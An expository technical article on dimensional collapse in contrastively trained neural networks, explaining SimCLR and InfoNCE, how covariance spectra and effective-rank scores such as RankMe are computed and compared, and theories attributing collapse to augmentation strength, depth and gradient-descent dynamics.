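# Dimensional collapse in contrastively trained networks and its effect on transfer

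## Contrastive training, dimensional collapse and how it is measured

In dimensional collapse, a neural network's outputs vary along only some of the available directions and hardly at all along the rest. For example, an image network may describe each picture with 2,048 numbers, called features, yet the features of a million different pictures may lie close to a subspace of far fewer dimensions. Collapse is common in networks trained contrastively, which learn without human labels to give similar features to two altered copies of one input and different features to unrelated inputs. Engineers train these networks to reuse the features on other tasks, so the practical question is whether collapse hurts performance on those tasks. Researchers disagree about that and about why collapse happens, partly because papers measure collapse differently and use the word "rank" for several different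 quantities.

### How contrastive training works

The standard example of contrastive training is SimCLR, introduced by Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. It randomly alters each of the $N$ unlabelled images in a batch twice, producing $2N$ pictures. Each alteration, or augmentation, crops a random patch and resizes it, distorts the colours and blurs the result. The two altered copies of an image, called views, form a positive pair. For any given view, the $2(N-1)$ views of other images serve as negatives, examples that it should not resemble. SimCLR does not select these negatives, so some may show the same kind of object as the view. The default batch of 4,096 images gives each view 8,190 negatives. Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026) note in *IConE* that learning stalls when very small batches provide too few negatives.

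Each view passes through a backbone and then a projector. The backbone, here a ResNet-50 (a convolutional image network with 50 layers), turns the view into a vector $h$ of 2,048 numbers, called the backbone features. The projector, a small two-layer network, turns $h$ into a vector $z$ of 128 numbers, called the projector output. The training loss applies to $z$, but after training, engineers discard the projector and keep the backbone. Many papers call the $h$ vectors "representations" and the $z$ vectors "embeddings", and a reader who confuses the two will misread most results on collapse.

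For a positive pair of views $i$ and $j$, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the projector outputs for the two views, and $\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = u^\top v / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$ is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. The index $k$ runs over all $2N$ views except $i$, so the denominator includes the partner $j$ and all the negatives. The temperature $\tau > 0$ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. When $\tau$ is small, the few negatives most similar to view $i$ dominate the sum. The total loss averages $\ell_{i,j}$ over every positive pair, in both orders. Chen and colleagues call it NT-Xent, but the usual name is InfoNCE, after a loss that van den Oord, Li and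 Vinyals introduced in 2018. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of a contrastive loss to 1993.

The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability that a classifier would assign to the correct partner among $2N-1$ candidates. Training raises that probability by pulling the two views of one image together and pushing views of different images apart. If the network produced the same vector for every input, every similarity would equal 1 and the fraction would be $1/(2N-1)$. With a batch of 4,096, the loss would then be $\log 8191 \approx 9.0$, the same as guessing at random. The loss therefore strongly penalizes this state.

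The augmentations determine which properties of an image the network learns to ignore. To match two views of one image, it has to rely on properties that survive the augmentation, and its features become invariant to the rest, meaning that they barely change when those properties do. Chen and colleagues found that cropping alone was not enough. Two crops of one photograph tend to have similar colour distributions, so a network could match them by comparing colour histograms and learn little else. When they raised the strength of the colour distortion from one eighth of its standard value to the full value, accuracy on ImageNet, the large set of labelled photographs used in most of this work, rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. Adding blur raised it to 64.5%. The same increase in colour distortion lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%.

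Those accuracies for SimCLR come from a linear probe, in which researchers freeze the backbone, compute its features for a labelled dataset and train a single linear classifier on them. Because the classifier can only take a weighted sum of the features, its accuracy measures how much information is easily available in them, which can be much less than they contain. Transfer means using the features on a dataset or task other than the one used in training. Researchers test it with a linear probe on the new dataset or by fine-tuning, which continues to train the whole network on that dataset. The best SimCLR model reached 76.5% under a linear probe on ImageNet, matching a ResNet-50 trained on the labels. After fine-tuning, it matched or beat a strong supervised baseline on 10 of 12 other image datasets.

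SimCLR is now mostly of historical interest, but contrastive training is still in use. In its most common current form, the positive pair is an image and its caption. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) describes this approach as the dominant one for transferable visual features. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks image components for multimodal language models, and the top six are all networks of this type from the SigLIP 2 family. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model for search, retrieval and recommendation that was trained on text, images, audio and video with an InfoNCE-type loss.

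### Complete collapse and dimensional collapse

If training only pulled positive pairs together, the network could minimize the loss by mapping every input to the same point. This is called complete collapse, and the resulting features carry no information about the input. Contrastive methods avoid it by also pushing negative pairs apart. Other methods use no negatives and avoid it in other ways, such as taking the targets from a second, slowly changing copy of the network.

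The term "dimensional collapse" comes from work on methods of that second kind. In *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a backbone and a projector on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The loss was just the squared distance between the outputs for two views, and the projector had only two outputs so that they could be plotted. With no safeguard, the network mapped every picture to the same point, and a linear probe reached 28.56% accuracy. They then added a batch normalisation layer at the end of the projector, which rescales each output coordinate to have a variance of one across the batch and so prevents the outputs from all being the same. The outputs now spread out along a line, because the two coordinates varied together, and accuracy rose to 69.52%. A layer that also removes the correlation between coordinates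 spread the outputs over the plane and raised accuracy to 72.45%.

Hua and colleagues repeated the comparison with 128 projector outputs.

| Final layer of the projector | Average standard deviation per coordinate | Average strength of correlation between coordinates | Training loss | Linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 35.44% |
| Batch normalisation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 7.01 | 70.85% |
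| Decorrelating normalisation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 39.04 | 84.41% |

The training loss is not a useful warning sign, since the lowest loss goes with the worst features. Tests for dimensional collapse instead look at how coordinates vary jointly, because checking that each one varies is not enough. In the batch normalisation row, every coordinate has exactly the required spread, but the coordinates are nearly copies of one another. If every pair among 128 such coordinates had a correlation of 0.99, a single direction would hold 99% of the total variance.

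The step from 70.85% to 84.41% is large, but it doesn't show the effect of collapse in general, because it comes from a method without negatives, on very small images, and is not a test of transfer. Contrastive training might be expected to avoid collapse, since negatives drive the outputs of different images apart and so could spread them across every available direction. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) tests whether this happens.

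### The covariance spectrum

Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs, that is, 100 passes through the training images, with a ResNet-50 backbone, a two-layer projector and a batch size of 4,096. They then ran the validation images through the network, collected the 128-dimensional projector outputs $z_1, \dots, z_N$ and calculated the covariance of every pair of coordinates $a$ and $b$:

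$$C_{ab} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (z_{n,a} - \bar z_a)(z_{n,b} - \bar z_b)$$

Here $z_{n,a}$ is coordinate $a$ of output $z_n$, and $\bar z_a$ is the average of that coordinate over all the outputs. These values make up the covariance matrix $C$. For vectors of $d$ numbers, $C$ is a table of $d$ rows and $d$ columns. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ records how coordinates $a$ and $b$ vary together, and the diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate by itself. A matrix of this kind always has $d$ perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the features vary independently of one another in the sense of having no correlation. The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the $k$-th of them. Sorted from largest to smallest, the eigenvalues make up the spectrum. A flat spectrum means isotropic features, with equal variance in every direction. An eigenvalue of zero means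 that all the inputs agree exactly along that direction, so that it cannot distinguish any input from any other.

Jing and colleagues plotted the spectrum on a logarithmic scale and found that some of the 128 values dropped to zero. Contrastive training had prevented complete collapse but left some directions unused. This observation started the literature on dimensional collapse in contrastive networks, but it comes from one training recipe and concerns only the projector output, which is normally discarded after training. The backbone features have their own spectrum, whose shape depends on whether training included a projector.

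Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026), in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, applied Jing and colleagues' procedure to three families of image-text models, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. They computed one covariance matrix from about 1.4 million images and another from a million captions, scaled each so that its eigenvalues summed to one, and averaged the two. Every model's spectrum dipped sharply, though less abruptly than SimCLR's, and the low-variance directions still varied a little. The number of directions below a cut-off of about $10^{-3.6}$ was 14 of 512 in the smallest CLIP model, 164 of 768 in the CLIP model that gives the paper its title, and 405 of 1,024 in the larger SigLIP 2 model.

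Part of the apparent growth of collapse with width could come from using the same cut-off, 0.00025, for both model widths. When the eigenvalues sum to one, the average eigenvalue is about 0.0020 in a 512-dimensional model and 0.0010 in a 1,024-dimensional one. A direction therefore falls below the cut-off at about a quarter of the average variance in the wider model and at about an eighth in the narrower one. Grzywaczewski and colleagues concede that the best cut-off probably depends on the model, but they argue that the dip is more than a numerical artefact because some other networks have none. For example, the spectrum of DINOv2, an image-only model, decays smoothly along nearly its whole length.

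### From a spectrum to one number

Plots are hard to compare across hundreds of training runs, so researchers reduce each one to a score. The oldest such score is the rank of the feature matrix, the $N \times K$ matrix $Z$ whose rows are the feature vectors. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ measure the length of the data along perpendicular directions, and its strict rank is the number of singular values greater than zero. If each column of $Z$ has mean zero, the covariance eigenvalues are $\lambda_k = \sigma_k^2/N$, so a direction whose $\sigma$ is ten times smaller has a $\lambda$ a hundred times smaller. Jing and colleagues plot the singular values of the covariance matrix $C$, which are the $\lambda_k$ rather than the $\sigma_k$.

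Strict rank is almost useless on real features because rounding errors turn singular values that should be zero into tiny positive numbers, and a direction with one millionth of the variance of another counts just as much. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026), a study of methods that learn by predicting features, uses the term "soft collapse" for features that technically have full rank but effectively occupy only a few dimensions. One remedy is to count only singular values above a threshold. The usual numerical rule sets this threshold at the largest singular value multiplied by the larger dimension of the matrix and by a constant of about $10^{-7}$. For a matrix of 25,600 rows and 2,048 columns, the threshold is about a quarter of one per cent of the largest singular value.

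The other repair is to count smoothly, and a score that does so is an effective rank. The one in widest use for this purpose is RankMe, from Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *RankMe*, who took the formula from a 2007 paper by Roy and Vetterli and proposed it as a label-free predictor of transfer, a use in which its record is mixed. It turns the singular values into proportions and takes the exponential of their entropy:

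$$\mathrm{RankMe}(Z) = \exp\Big(-\sum_{k=1}^{\min(N,K)} p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_m \sigma_m} + \epsilon$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite when a singular value is zero. Entropy measures how evenly the proportions are spread. If $r$ singular values are equal and the others are zero, every nonzero $p_k$ is $1/r$, the entropy is $\log r$ and RankMe is $r$. RankMe varies continuously between these cases.

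As a small example of the smooth count, suppose eight inputs have four features each. Each feature is nonzero for only two inputs, and each input is nonzero in only one feature. The two nonzero values are 7.07 and −7.07 in the first two features, and 0.707 and −0.707 in the last two. Every feature column has mean zero, and because the columns are perpendicular, the singular values are their lengths: 10, 10, 1 and 1.

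None of these is zero, so the strict rank is 4. The singular values sum to 22, so their proportions are 0.455, 0.455, 0.045 and 0.045. The entropy of these proportions is 0.998, and RankMe is its exponential, 2.71. Some papers, including *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026), apply the same entropy to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which amounts to squaring the singular values first. The squares are 100, 100, 1 and 1, so the proportions become 0.495, 0.495, 0.005 and 0.005, and the score drops to 2.11. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) reviews a third score, which divides the sum of the squares by the largest square. Papers call it the stable rank or, when they compute it from covariance eigenvalues, NE Sum. Here it is 202/100, or 2.02.

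The two weak directions hold 1% of the variance. Together they add 0.7 to RankMe, about 0.1 to the score based on the entropy of the squares, and 0.02 to the stable rank. For any spectrum, RankMe is the highest of the three scores and the stable rank the lowest, unless all three are equal. However, the scores can differ on which of two networks has collapsed further.

| Singular values | Strict rank | RankMe | Same entropy on the squares | Sum of squares over largest square |
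|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10, 10, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.71 | 2.11 | 2.02 |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 3.63 | 2.68 | 1.48 |
| 10, 10, 0, 0 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The singular value spectrum 10, 4, 4, 4 is much less collapsed than 10, 10, 1, 1 by RankMe but more collapsed by stable rank, because stable rank depends heavily on how much the largest singular value exceeds the others. When papers disagree on whether a treatment raises or lowers "effective rank", the first thing to check is whether they use the same formula.

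Definitions of effective rank sometimes agree closely on trained networks. Garrido and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between RankMe and the thresholded count. But when they ran the same network on datasets other than its training set, ImageNet, RankMe was about 50% lower while the thresholded count hardly changed. They suggest that some features appear less often in the new images, so the embeddings vary less along the corresponding directions without becoming constant, which lowers RankMe but barely affects the thresholded count. Effective rank therefore depends on the inputs as well as the network.

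### Why scores are hard to compare

The effective rank of a matrix with $N$ rows and $K$ columns cannot exceed $\min(N,K)$, the maximum number of nonzero singular values. A score of 100 is therefore close to the maximum for SimCLR's 128-dimensional projector output, but a sign of severe collapse in its 2,048 backbone features. The number of inputs also limits the score, so a layer of 2,048 features measured on one batch of 256 images will score at most 256, however evenly the features spread. Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 images. They found that 10,000 were enough to recover more than 95% of the final value for 2,048-dimensional outputs, and that RankMe needs more images to settle than the thresholded count because it depends on the exact size of every singular value.

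Dividing RankMe by the layer width only partly corrects for its dependence on width. Arputharaj and colleagues generated artificial spectra in which the $i$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, for widths from 100 to 5,000. RankMe grew with width in every case. When the spectrum was flat, or flat with a sharp drop at the end, RankMe grew in proportion to width, so the division removed the effect. When the spectrum decayed steadily ($\alpha > 0$), RankMe grew more slowly than the width, so the divided score fell as the layer widened even though $\alpha$ stayed the same. The two scores therefore rank networks with such spectra in opposite orders, with only the raw score favoring the wider one.

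A wide projector can also make the effective rank misleadingly high. Garrido and colleagues trained some networks on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, with a projector that had 8,192 outputs on top of a backbone with 2,048. Some runs had an effective rank above 2,048. The projector is nonlinear, so it can bend a 2,048-dimensional surface to span more than 2,048 linear directions, much as a wire bent into a coil extends in three dimensions but is still one-dimensional. It cannot add independent degrees of freedom that the backbone did not supply, and Garrido and colleagues counted every such score as 2,048. Effective rank measures how many linear directions the outputs span, while intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface, estimated from the distances between neighbouring points.

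Subtracting the average feature vector first can change the score a lot. Jing and colleagues and *The JEPA Paradox in Language* subtract it, but the RankMe formula does not. In the earlier example of eight inputs with singular values 10, 10, 1 and 1, adding 3.52 to the third feature of every input does not change the differences between inputs, so the covariance matrix stays the same. But the third singular value of the raw matrix becomes $\sqrt{1 + 8 \times 3.52^2} \approx 10$, and RankMe rises from 2.71 to 3.34. Adding 35.4 instead makes the third singular value about 100, far larger than the others, and RankMe falls to 1.84. A shared offset can therefore hide a collapse or imitate one, though it changes the strict rank by at most one. Real features have such offsets. Grzywaczewski and colleagues recount that researchers have repeatedly found features confined to a narrow cone, which means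 that they share a large common component. The equality between NE Sum and the stable rank also fails if the mean is not subtracted.

The measured rank depends on the choice of layer as well as the formula. Garrido and colleagues compute RankMe on the projector output and use it to judge the backbone features, relying on an observed link between the quality of the two. For DINO, whose projector ends in a clustering layer, they use the vectors just before that layer. Arputharaj and colleagues apply the same formula to the backbone features of 260 vision models, because public repositories of trained networks typically supply only the backbone. Both groups call the result RankMe. In a standard SimCLR network, however, the projector value could not exceed 128 while the backbone value could reach 2,048, and the two layers may have collapsed to quite different degrees. The term is unambiguous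 only for methods that train without a projector, such as that of Almpanakis and Kreshuk, where the loss acts directly on the backbone features.

Garrido and colleagues advise using RankMe only to compare runs of one training method, such as SimCLR at several temperatures, even when the layer, width, images and formula are the same. Two methods can produce features with the same effective rank but different quality, because rank is only one of the things that affect performance.

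## The view that collapse is a fault of optimisation

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights slightly to lower the loss. Many different networks may have a similarly low loss, and the one gradient descent reaches depends on the starting weights, the step size, the number of layers and the length of training. On one view of dimensional collapse, these settings explain why the trained network uses fewer directions than the data would support.

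Jing and colleagues argued for this view in Meta AI's *Understanding and mitigating dimensional collapse in contrastive learning methods* (2022), which reported collapse in SimCLR. They found that about 30 of the 128 singular values of the projector output had dropped to zero, and derived two ways training could produce this spectrum. One operates when the augmentations cause more variation along some direction than the data do. The other operates even with weak augmentations, provided the network has more than one layer. Both derivations use gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, which turns training into a differential equation for the weights.

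### Augmentation that outweighs the data

The simplest case is a single linear layer with output $z = Wx$, where $W$ is a weight matrix. The augmentation adds random noise to the input $x_i$ to give a second view $x_i'$. The loss is a form of InfoNCE that measures similarity by $-|z_i - z_j|^2/2$ and, unlike SimCLR's, does not rescale the outputs to unit length.

Under gradient flow, the weights change at the rate $dW/dt = -G$, where $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$. The loss depends on the outputs only through differences such as $z_i - z_j = W(x_i - x_j)$, so $W$ factors out of the gradient:

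$$\frac{dW}{dt} = WX, \qquad X = \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij}(x_i - x_j)(x_i - x_j)^\top - \sum_i (1 - \alpha_{ii})(x_i' - x_i)(x_i' - x_i)^\top$$

The first sum is a weighted covariance of the data and the second is a weighted covariance of the augmentation. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the probability the network currently assigns to image $j$ being the partner of image $i$, so $\alpha_{ii}$ is the probability it assigns to the right partner. The wrong partners for image $i$ have a total probability of $1 - \alpha_{ii}$, which is also the weight on that image's augmentation term. Along any direction, $X$ is therefore positive if, on this weighted average, different images differ more than two views of one image do, and negative if the views differ more. For example, if colour distortion changes the tint of a photograph more than tint varies between photographs, $X$ is negative along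 the tint direction.

If $X$ stays constant, the equation has an exact solution, $W(t) = W(0)\exp(Xt)$. Because $X$ is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors $u_k$ with eigenvalues $a_k$, and the solution separates into one equation for each:

$$W(t)\,u_k = e^{a_k t}\, W(0)\,u_k$$

The layer's response to an input along $u_k$ grows exponentially if $a_k$ is positive and decays towards zero if $a_k$ is negative. If two directions have eigenvalues of +0.5 and −0.5 and the layer starts out equally sensitive to both, it becomes more sensitive to the first and less sensitive to the second.

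| Time $t$ | Response along the +0.5 direction | Response along the −0.5 direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.61 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.72 | 0.37 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 7.39 | 0.14 | 55 |

Variance depends on the square of the response, so if the inputs vary equally along both directions, the output variance along the stronger direction is about 3,000 times that along the weaker one by $t = 4$. The weaker direction retains less than 2% of its initial variance.

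Jing and colleagues checked the result in a simulation with a 16×16 weight matrix. The data were Gaussian with equal variance in all 16 directions, and the augmentation added noise in eight of them. When the noise was strong, some singular values of the weight matrix vanished. Because the noise reached only eight directions, $X$ could have at most eight negative eigenvalues, so this process could remove at most eight dimensions.

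The main simplification is treating $X$ as constant. In a real run, the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ depend on the outputs, so $X$ changes as $W$ does. When the network becomes good at picking the right partner, $\alpha_{ii}$ approaches 1, both sums shrink and growth slows, whereas in the formula the strong directions grow forever. The simplification has less effect on which directions disappear. As a direction fades from the outputs, it stops influencing the probabilities, and if the directions vary independently, the comparison along it becomes unweighted. In that case, the direction can disappear completely only if views of one image differ more along it than different images do.

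A bigger problem for the optimisation view is that gradient descent is hardly at fault here. Ignoring a direction that mostly carries noise lowers a linear layer's loss, and gradient flow moves the weights to reduce the loss, so the collapse comes from the choice of augmentation. Jing and colleagues also point out that the argument assumes a network of limited capacity. A linear layer can only amplify or shrink a direction, while a deeper network might extract useful signal from the noise. They expect strong augmentation to cause collapse in nonlinear networks too, but what counts as "strong" would then depend on more complicated properties of the augmentation and on what the network can compute.

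### Why depth makes small directions lag

The stronger argument for blaming gradient descent starts from weak augmentation. Suppose that every eigenvalue of $X$ is positive, so that every direction helps to tell images apart. A single linear layer then loses no dimension. Now replace it with two linear layers, $z = W_2 W_1 x$. This network can compute exactly the same functions, but it learns differently, because the rate of change of each matrix depends on the other:

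$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^\top W_2 W_1 X, \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = W_2 W_1 X W_1^\top$$

Each layer's matrix is the product of a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular directions and another rotation, so $W_1 = U_1 S_1 V_1^\top$ and $W_2 = U_2 S_2 V_2^\top$. The diagonal matrices $S_1$ and $S_2$ hold the singular values, which are the sizes of the stretches. The first layer sends its signals out along the columns of $U_1$, and the second layer stretches its input along the columns of $V_2$. If the two sets of directions differ, one signal from the first layer spreads over several stretches in the second.

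Jing and colleagues show that training brings the two sets together, an effect called weight alignment. Under the two equations above, the difference $W_1 W_1^\top - W_2^\top W_2$ never changes. Both terms grow during training, so the fixed difference becomes negligible beside them and the two matrices approach each other. Equal symmetric matrices have the same eigenvectors, which here are the columns of $U_1$ and of $V_2$. The product $V_2^\top U_1$ therefore approaches the identity matrix. It did so, apart from signs, in a simulation with two 16×16 layers.

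This result requires that $X$ stay positive definite, that the product $W_2 W_1$ never be zero, and that the singular values differ from one another. If several are equal, only the group as a whole aligns. Jing and colleagues chose starting weights with distinct singular values for the simulation, and they expect only this looser, group-wise alignment from ordinary random weights. The proof also shows that the weights keep growing and concludes that they grow without limit, which does not follow, because $X$ can shrink as the loss falls. Alignment is still plausible when the starting weights are very small, because the fixed difference is then tiny.

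Once the layers align, the rotations between them cancel, and each direction evolves by itself. With $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ as the singular values of the two layers along one direction, and $r = v^\top X v$ as the value of $X$ along the matching input direction $v$,

$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt} = r\,\sigma_1 \sigma_2^2, \qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt} = r\,\sigma_2 \sigma_1^2$$

If the two layers start equal, both equations reduce to $d\sigma/dt = r\sigma^3$, and the solution is

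$$\sigma(t) = \frac{\sigma(0)}{\sqrt{1 - 2r\,\sigma(0)^2\, t}}$$

Suppose two directions have the same rate constant, $r = 1$, and starting values of 1.0 and 0.1. By $t = 0.4$, the larger value has reached $1/\sqrt{0.2} \approx 2.24$, while the smaller has reached only 0.1004, so the ratio between them has risen from 10 to 22. In a single layer with the same $r$, the values would have reached 1.49 and 0.149, and the ratio would still be 10. Depth makes the proportional growth rate, $r\sigma^2$, increase with the current value, so the ratio between the larger and smaller values grows.

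The gap is much wider in the outputs than in the weights, because the two layers together stretch a direction by $\sigma^2$, so the output variance along it is proportional to $\sigma^4$. In the example, the variance ratio rises from 10,000 to about 250,000. On the logarithmic plots that researchers use to diagnose collapse, the weaker direction would look almost empty.

The two directions in this example are equally useful for telling images apart and differ only in their starting weights. Jing and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the number of layers in their toy networks. A network with one linear layer did not collapse, and each added layer left more directions of the output unused. Inserting ReLU functions, which replace negative numbers with zero, between the layers had a similar effect. They call this mechanism implicit regularisation, because it favours simple,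 low-rank solutions although no term in the loss rewards them.

However, the small directions grow more slowly but do not shrink. When $r$ is positive, $d\sigma/dt$ is never negative, so a singular value that starts above zero never reaches zero. The covariance matrix therefore "becomes low-rank" only in the relative sense measured by effective rank. The gap also depends on when training stops. If $X$ were constant, the strong direction would reach infinity at $t = 0.5$ and the weak one at $t = 50$, so $X$ must change before $t = 0.5$. In a real network, growth along the strong direction should slow once the network separates images well along it. If $r$ stays positive along the weak direction, that direction can keep growing and may catch up.

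Weight decay, which reduces every weight by a small fraction at each step, could make the lagging directions shrink. Jing and colleagues leave it out of their theory. With a decay rate $w$, the equation becomes $d\sigma/dt = r\sigma^3 - w\sigma$, so a direction shrinks if $\sigma^2 < w/r$. For $r = 1$ and $w = 0.02$, the threshold is $\sigma \approx 0.14$. The direction that starts at 1.0 grows and the one that starts at 0.1 shrinks towards zero, although both are equally useful.

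The theory also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the ImageNet run in which collapse appeared used LARS with a learning rate of 4.8. LARS sets a separate step size for each layer.

### Learning one direction at a time

If weak directions merely lag, the rank of the outputs should rise during training as they catch up one after another. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, observed this in full-sized networks. They began with an exactly solvable linear model trained with a simplified version of Barlow Twins. Barlow Twins uses no negatives and drives the matrix of correlations between the outputs for two views towards the identity matrix, so that each output coordinate agrees across views and is uncorrelated with the other coordinates.

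In this model, the important quantities are the eigenvalues $\gamma_j$ of a matrix that records how far the two views of an input agree along each direction. Directions with negative $\gamma_j$ go to zero. For a direction with positive $\gamma_j$, let $s_j$ be the corresponding singular value of the weights. The variance-like quantity $\gamma_j s_j^2$ stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly to 1. If the starting value $s_j(0)$ is small, the rise happens around

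$$\tau_j = \frac{-\log\big(s_j(0)^2\,\gamma_j\big)}{8\gamma_j}$$

The starting value affects this time only through a logarithm, so the time depends mostly on $\gamma_j$. Two directions with $\gamma = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, both starting at $s = 0.001$, rise at about $t = 1.7$ and $t = 20$. A researcher who stopped training at $t = 10$ would find values of 1 and 0.0003 and conclude that the second direction had collapsed. At $t = 25$ the values would be 1 and 0.98. So in this model, collapse among the learnable directions is a sign of unfinished training. The loss falls in steps, one for each new direction, with plateaus in between.

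The model also casts doubt on the generality of the strong-augmentation result. Independent noise in the two views averages out of the agreement matrix, so a very noisy direction still has a positive $\gamma$ and the network eventually learns it. In the contrastive model of Jing and colleagues, such a direction fades away. The simplified loss omits the normalisation step of real Barlow Twins, which would make noise matter, but the comparison suggests that the effect of strong augmentation depends on the loss as well as on the data.

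Simon and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 backbones with projectors on STL-10, a small photograph dataset, using the SimCLR, Barlow Twins and VICReg losses. VICReg penalizes low variance and correlated coordinates. With small starting weights and a small learning rate, the eigenvalues rose in separate steps under all three losses. With ordinary settings the steps blurred, but the eigenvalues still formed two bands, one that had grown and one that had not, and moved from the lower band to the upper during training. At least for Barlow Twins and VICReg, the network may then learn directions "a few at a time" rather than singly. The hidden layers, which engineers use for later tasks, showed steps at the same moments as the outputs.

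This is the best evidence that the gradual growth in the linear theory also occurs in practical contrastive networks, but it supports the theory's qualitative pattern much better than its details. Predictions from the networks' initial state agreed poorly with the runs, and predictions from the state after training captured a little over half of the span of the real outputs. Simon and colleagues also did not immediately see steps with BYOL, another method without negatives.

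The result makes training length important when interpreting reports of collapse. Jing and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, while Chen and colleagues trained SimCLR for up to 1,000. If the stepwise account is right, some of the roughly 30 empty directions might have filled in with more training. The two bands do not settle the question, because in a snapshot a direction that will grow later looks the same as one that has a negative $\gamma$ and never will.

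### Networks that are not linear

More recent theory has extended parts of the account to nonlinear networks. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) study deep ReLU networks that start with very small weights. These networks begin near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero although the loss falls in some directions, and training stalls there before it escapes. They prove that along the fastest escape route, the later layers are close to rank one, meaning that a single direction dominates. The guaranteed advantage of the largest singular value over the others grows with the fourth root of the layer's position, so it only doubles for a layer 16 times deeper. The first few layers can have a higher rank.

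Bantzis and colleagues cite the stepwise results for self-supervised networks as part of their motivation, but their theorem does not directly cover those networks because it requires a loss whose gradient is nonzero when every output is zero. The gradient of a contrastive loss on unnormalised outputs vanishes at that point, since the loss depends on differences or products of outputs. The proof also covers only the first escape, and Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that later escapes add rank step by step.

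Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how long the first stall lasts in deep networks with smooth activation functions. If $r$ layers start with small weights of scale $\varepsilon$, the waiting time grows, up to constant factors, as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for $r = 2$ and as $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ for $r \geq 3$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these expressions give about 5 for two layers, 100 for three and 10,000 for four. A delay can become a permanent loss because dimensions that have not emerged when training ends are missing from the final network.

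They also found that when the target contains several nonlinear features and the network has a single output, the features leave the saddle together, in fixed proportions, rather than one after another. This does not contradict the ResNet experiments, because a network with one output cannot show output directions appearing in turn. But it does mean that depth and small starting weights are not enough to guarantee stepwise learning.

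Neither theory covers SimCLR's nonlinear projector. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their theory cannot fully explain why a nonlinear projector prevents collapse in the backbone features. DirectCLR, their method without a trainable projector, is based on the alignment result, but it still relies on the last nonlinear block of the backbone to act as a projector. In *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026) object that Jing and colleagues studied the causes of collapse only in toy examples. Their alternative theory makes similar simplifications. It treats the last layers as linear and omits activation functions, batch normalisation and skip connections, although they test its implications on full networks.

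*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) finds that the stability of collapse depends on the activation function of the nonlinear projector. A smooth function such as Swish makes collapsed states unstable, so a small disturbance is enough to move the network away from them. Linear and ReLU projectors lack this property under gradient flow, but in practice finite step sizes and batch normalisation help them escape collapse. The proof assumes that the gradient does not vanish near collapse, which Chaudhry justifies by asymmetries between the network's two branches, such as blocking the gradient through one of them. The result applies less clearly to SimCLR, which treats its two views symmetrically. However, SimCLR's standard projector uses ReLU, so if Chaudhry is right, an analysis under gradient flow leaves out part of what keeps that projector from collapsing.

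### Changing the optimiser and leaving the data alone

A more direct test of the optimisation view is to keep the data fixed and change only the training procedure. *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (2025) includes a simple version, a simulation in which 50 points in a 50-dimensional space move under the repulsion between negatives. With a learning rate of 1, the points collapsed onto a single line. The proposed explanation is that large steps overshoot and shift the average of all the points. Once the points lie on a line, the gradient of InfoNCE is zero, so they stay there. Gradient flow cannot reproduce this failure, because infinitely small steps never overshoot. However, the simulation has no network and the points move freely, so it shows a possible cause but not how often it occurs in practice.

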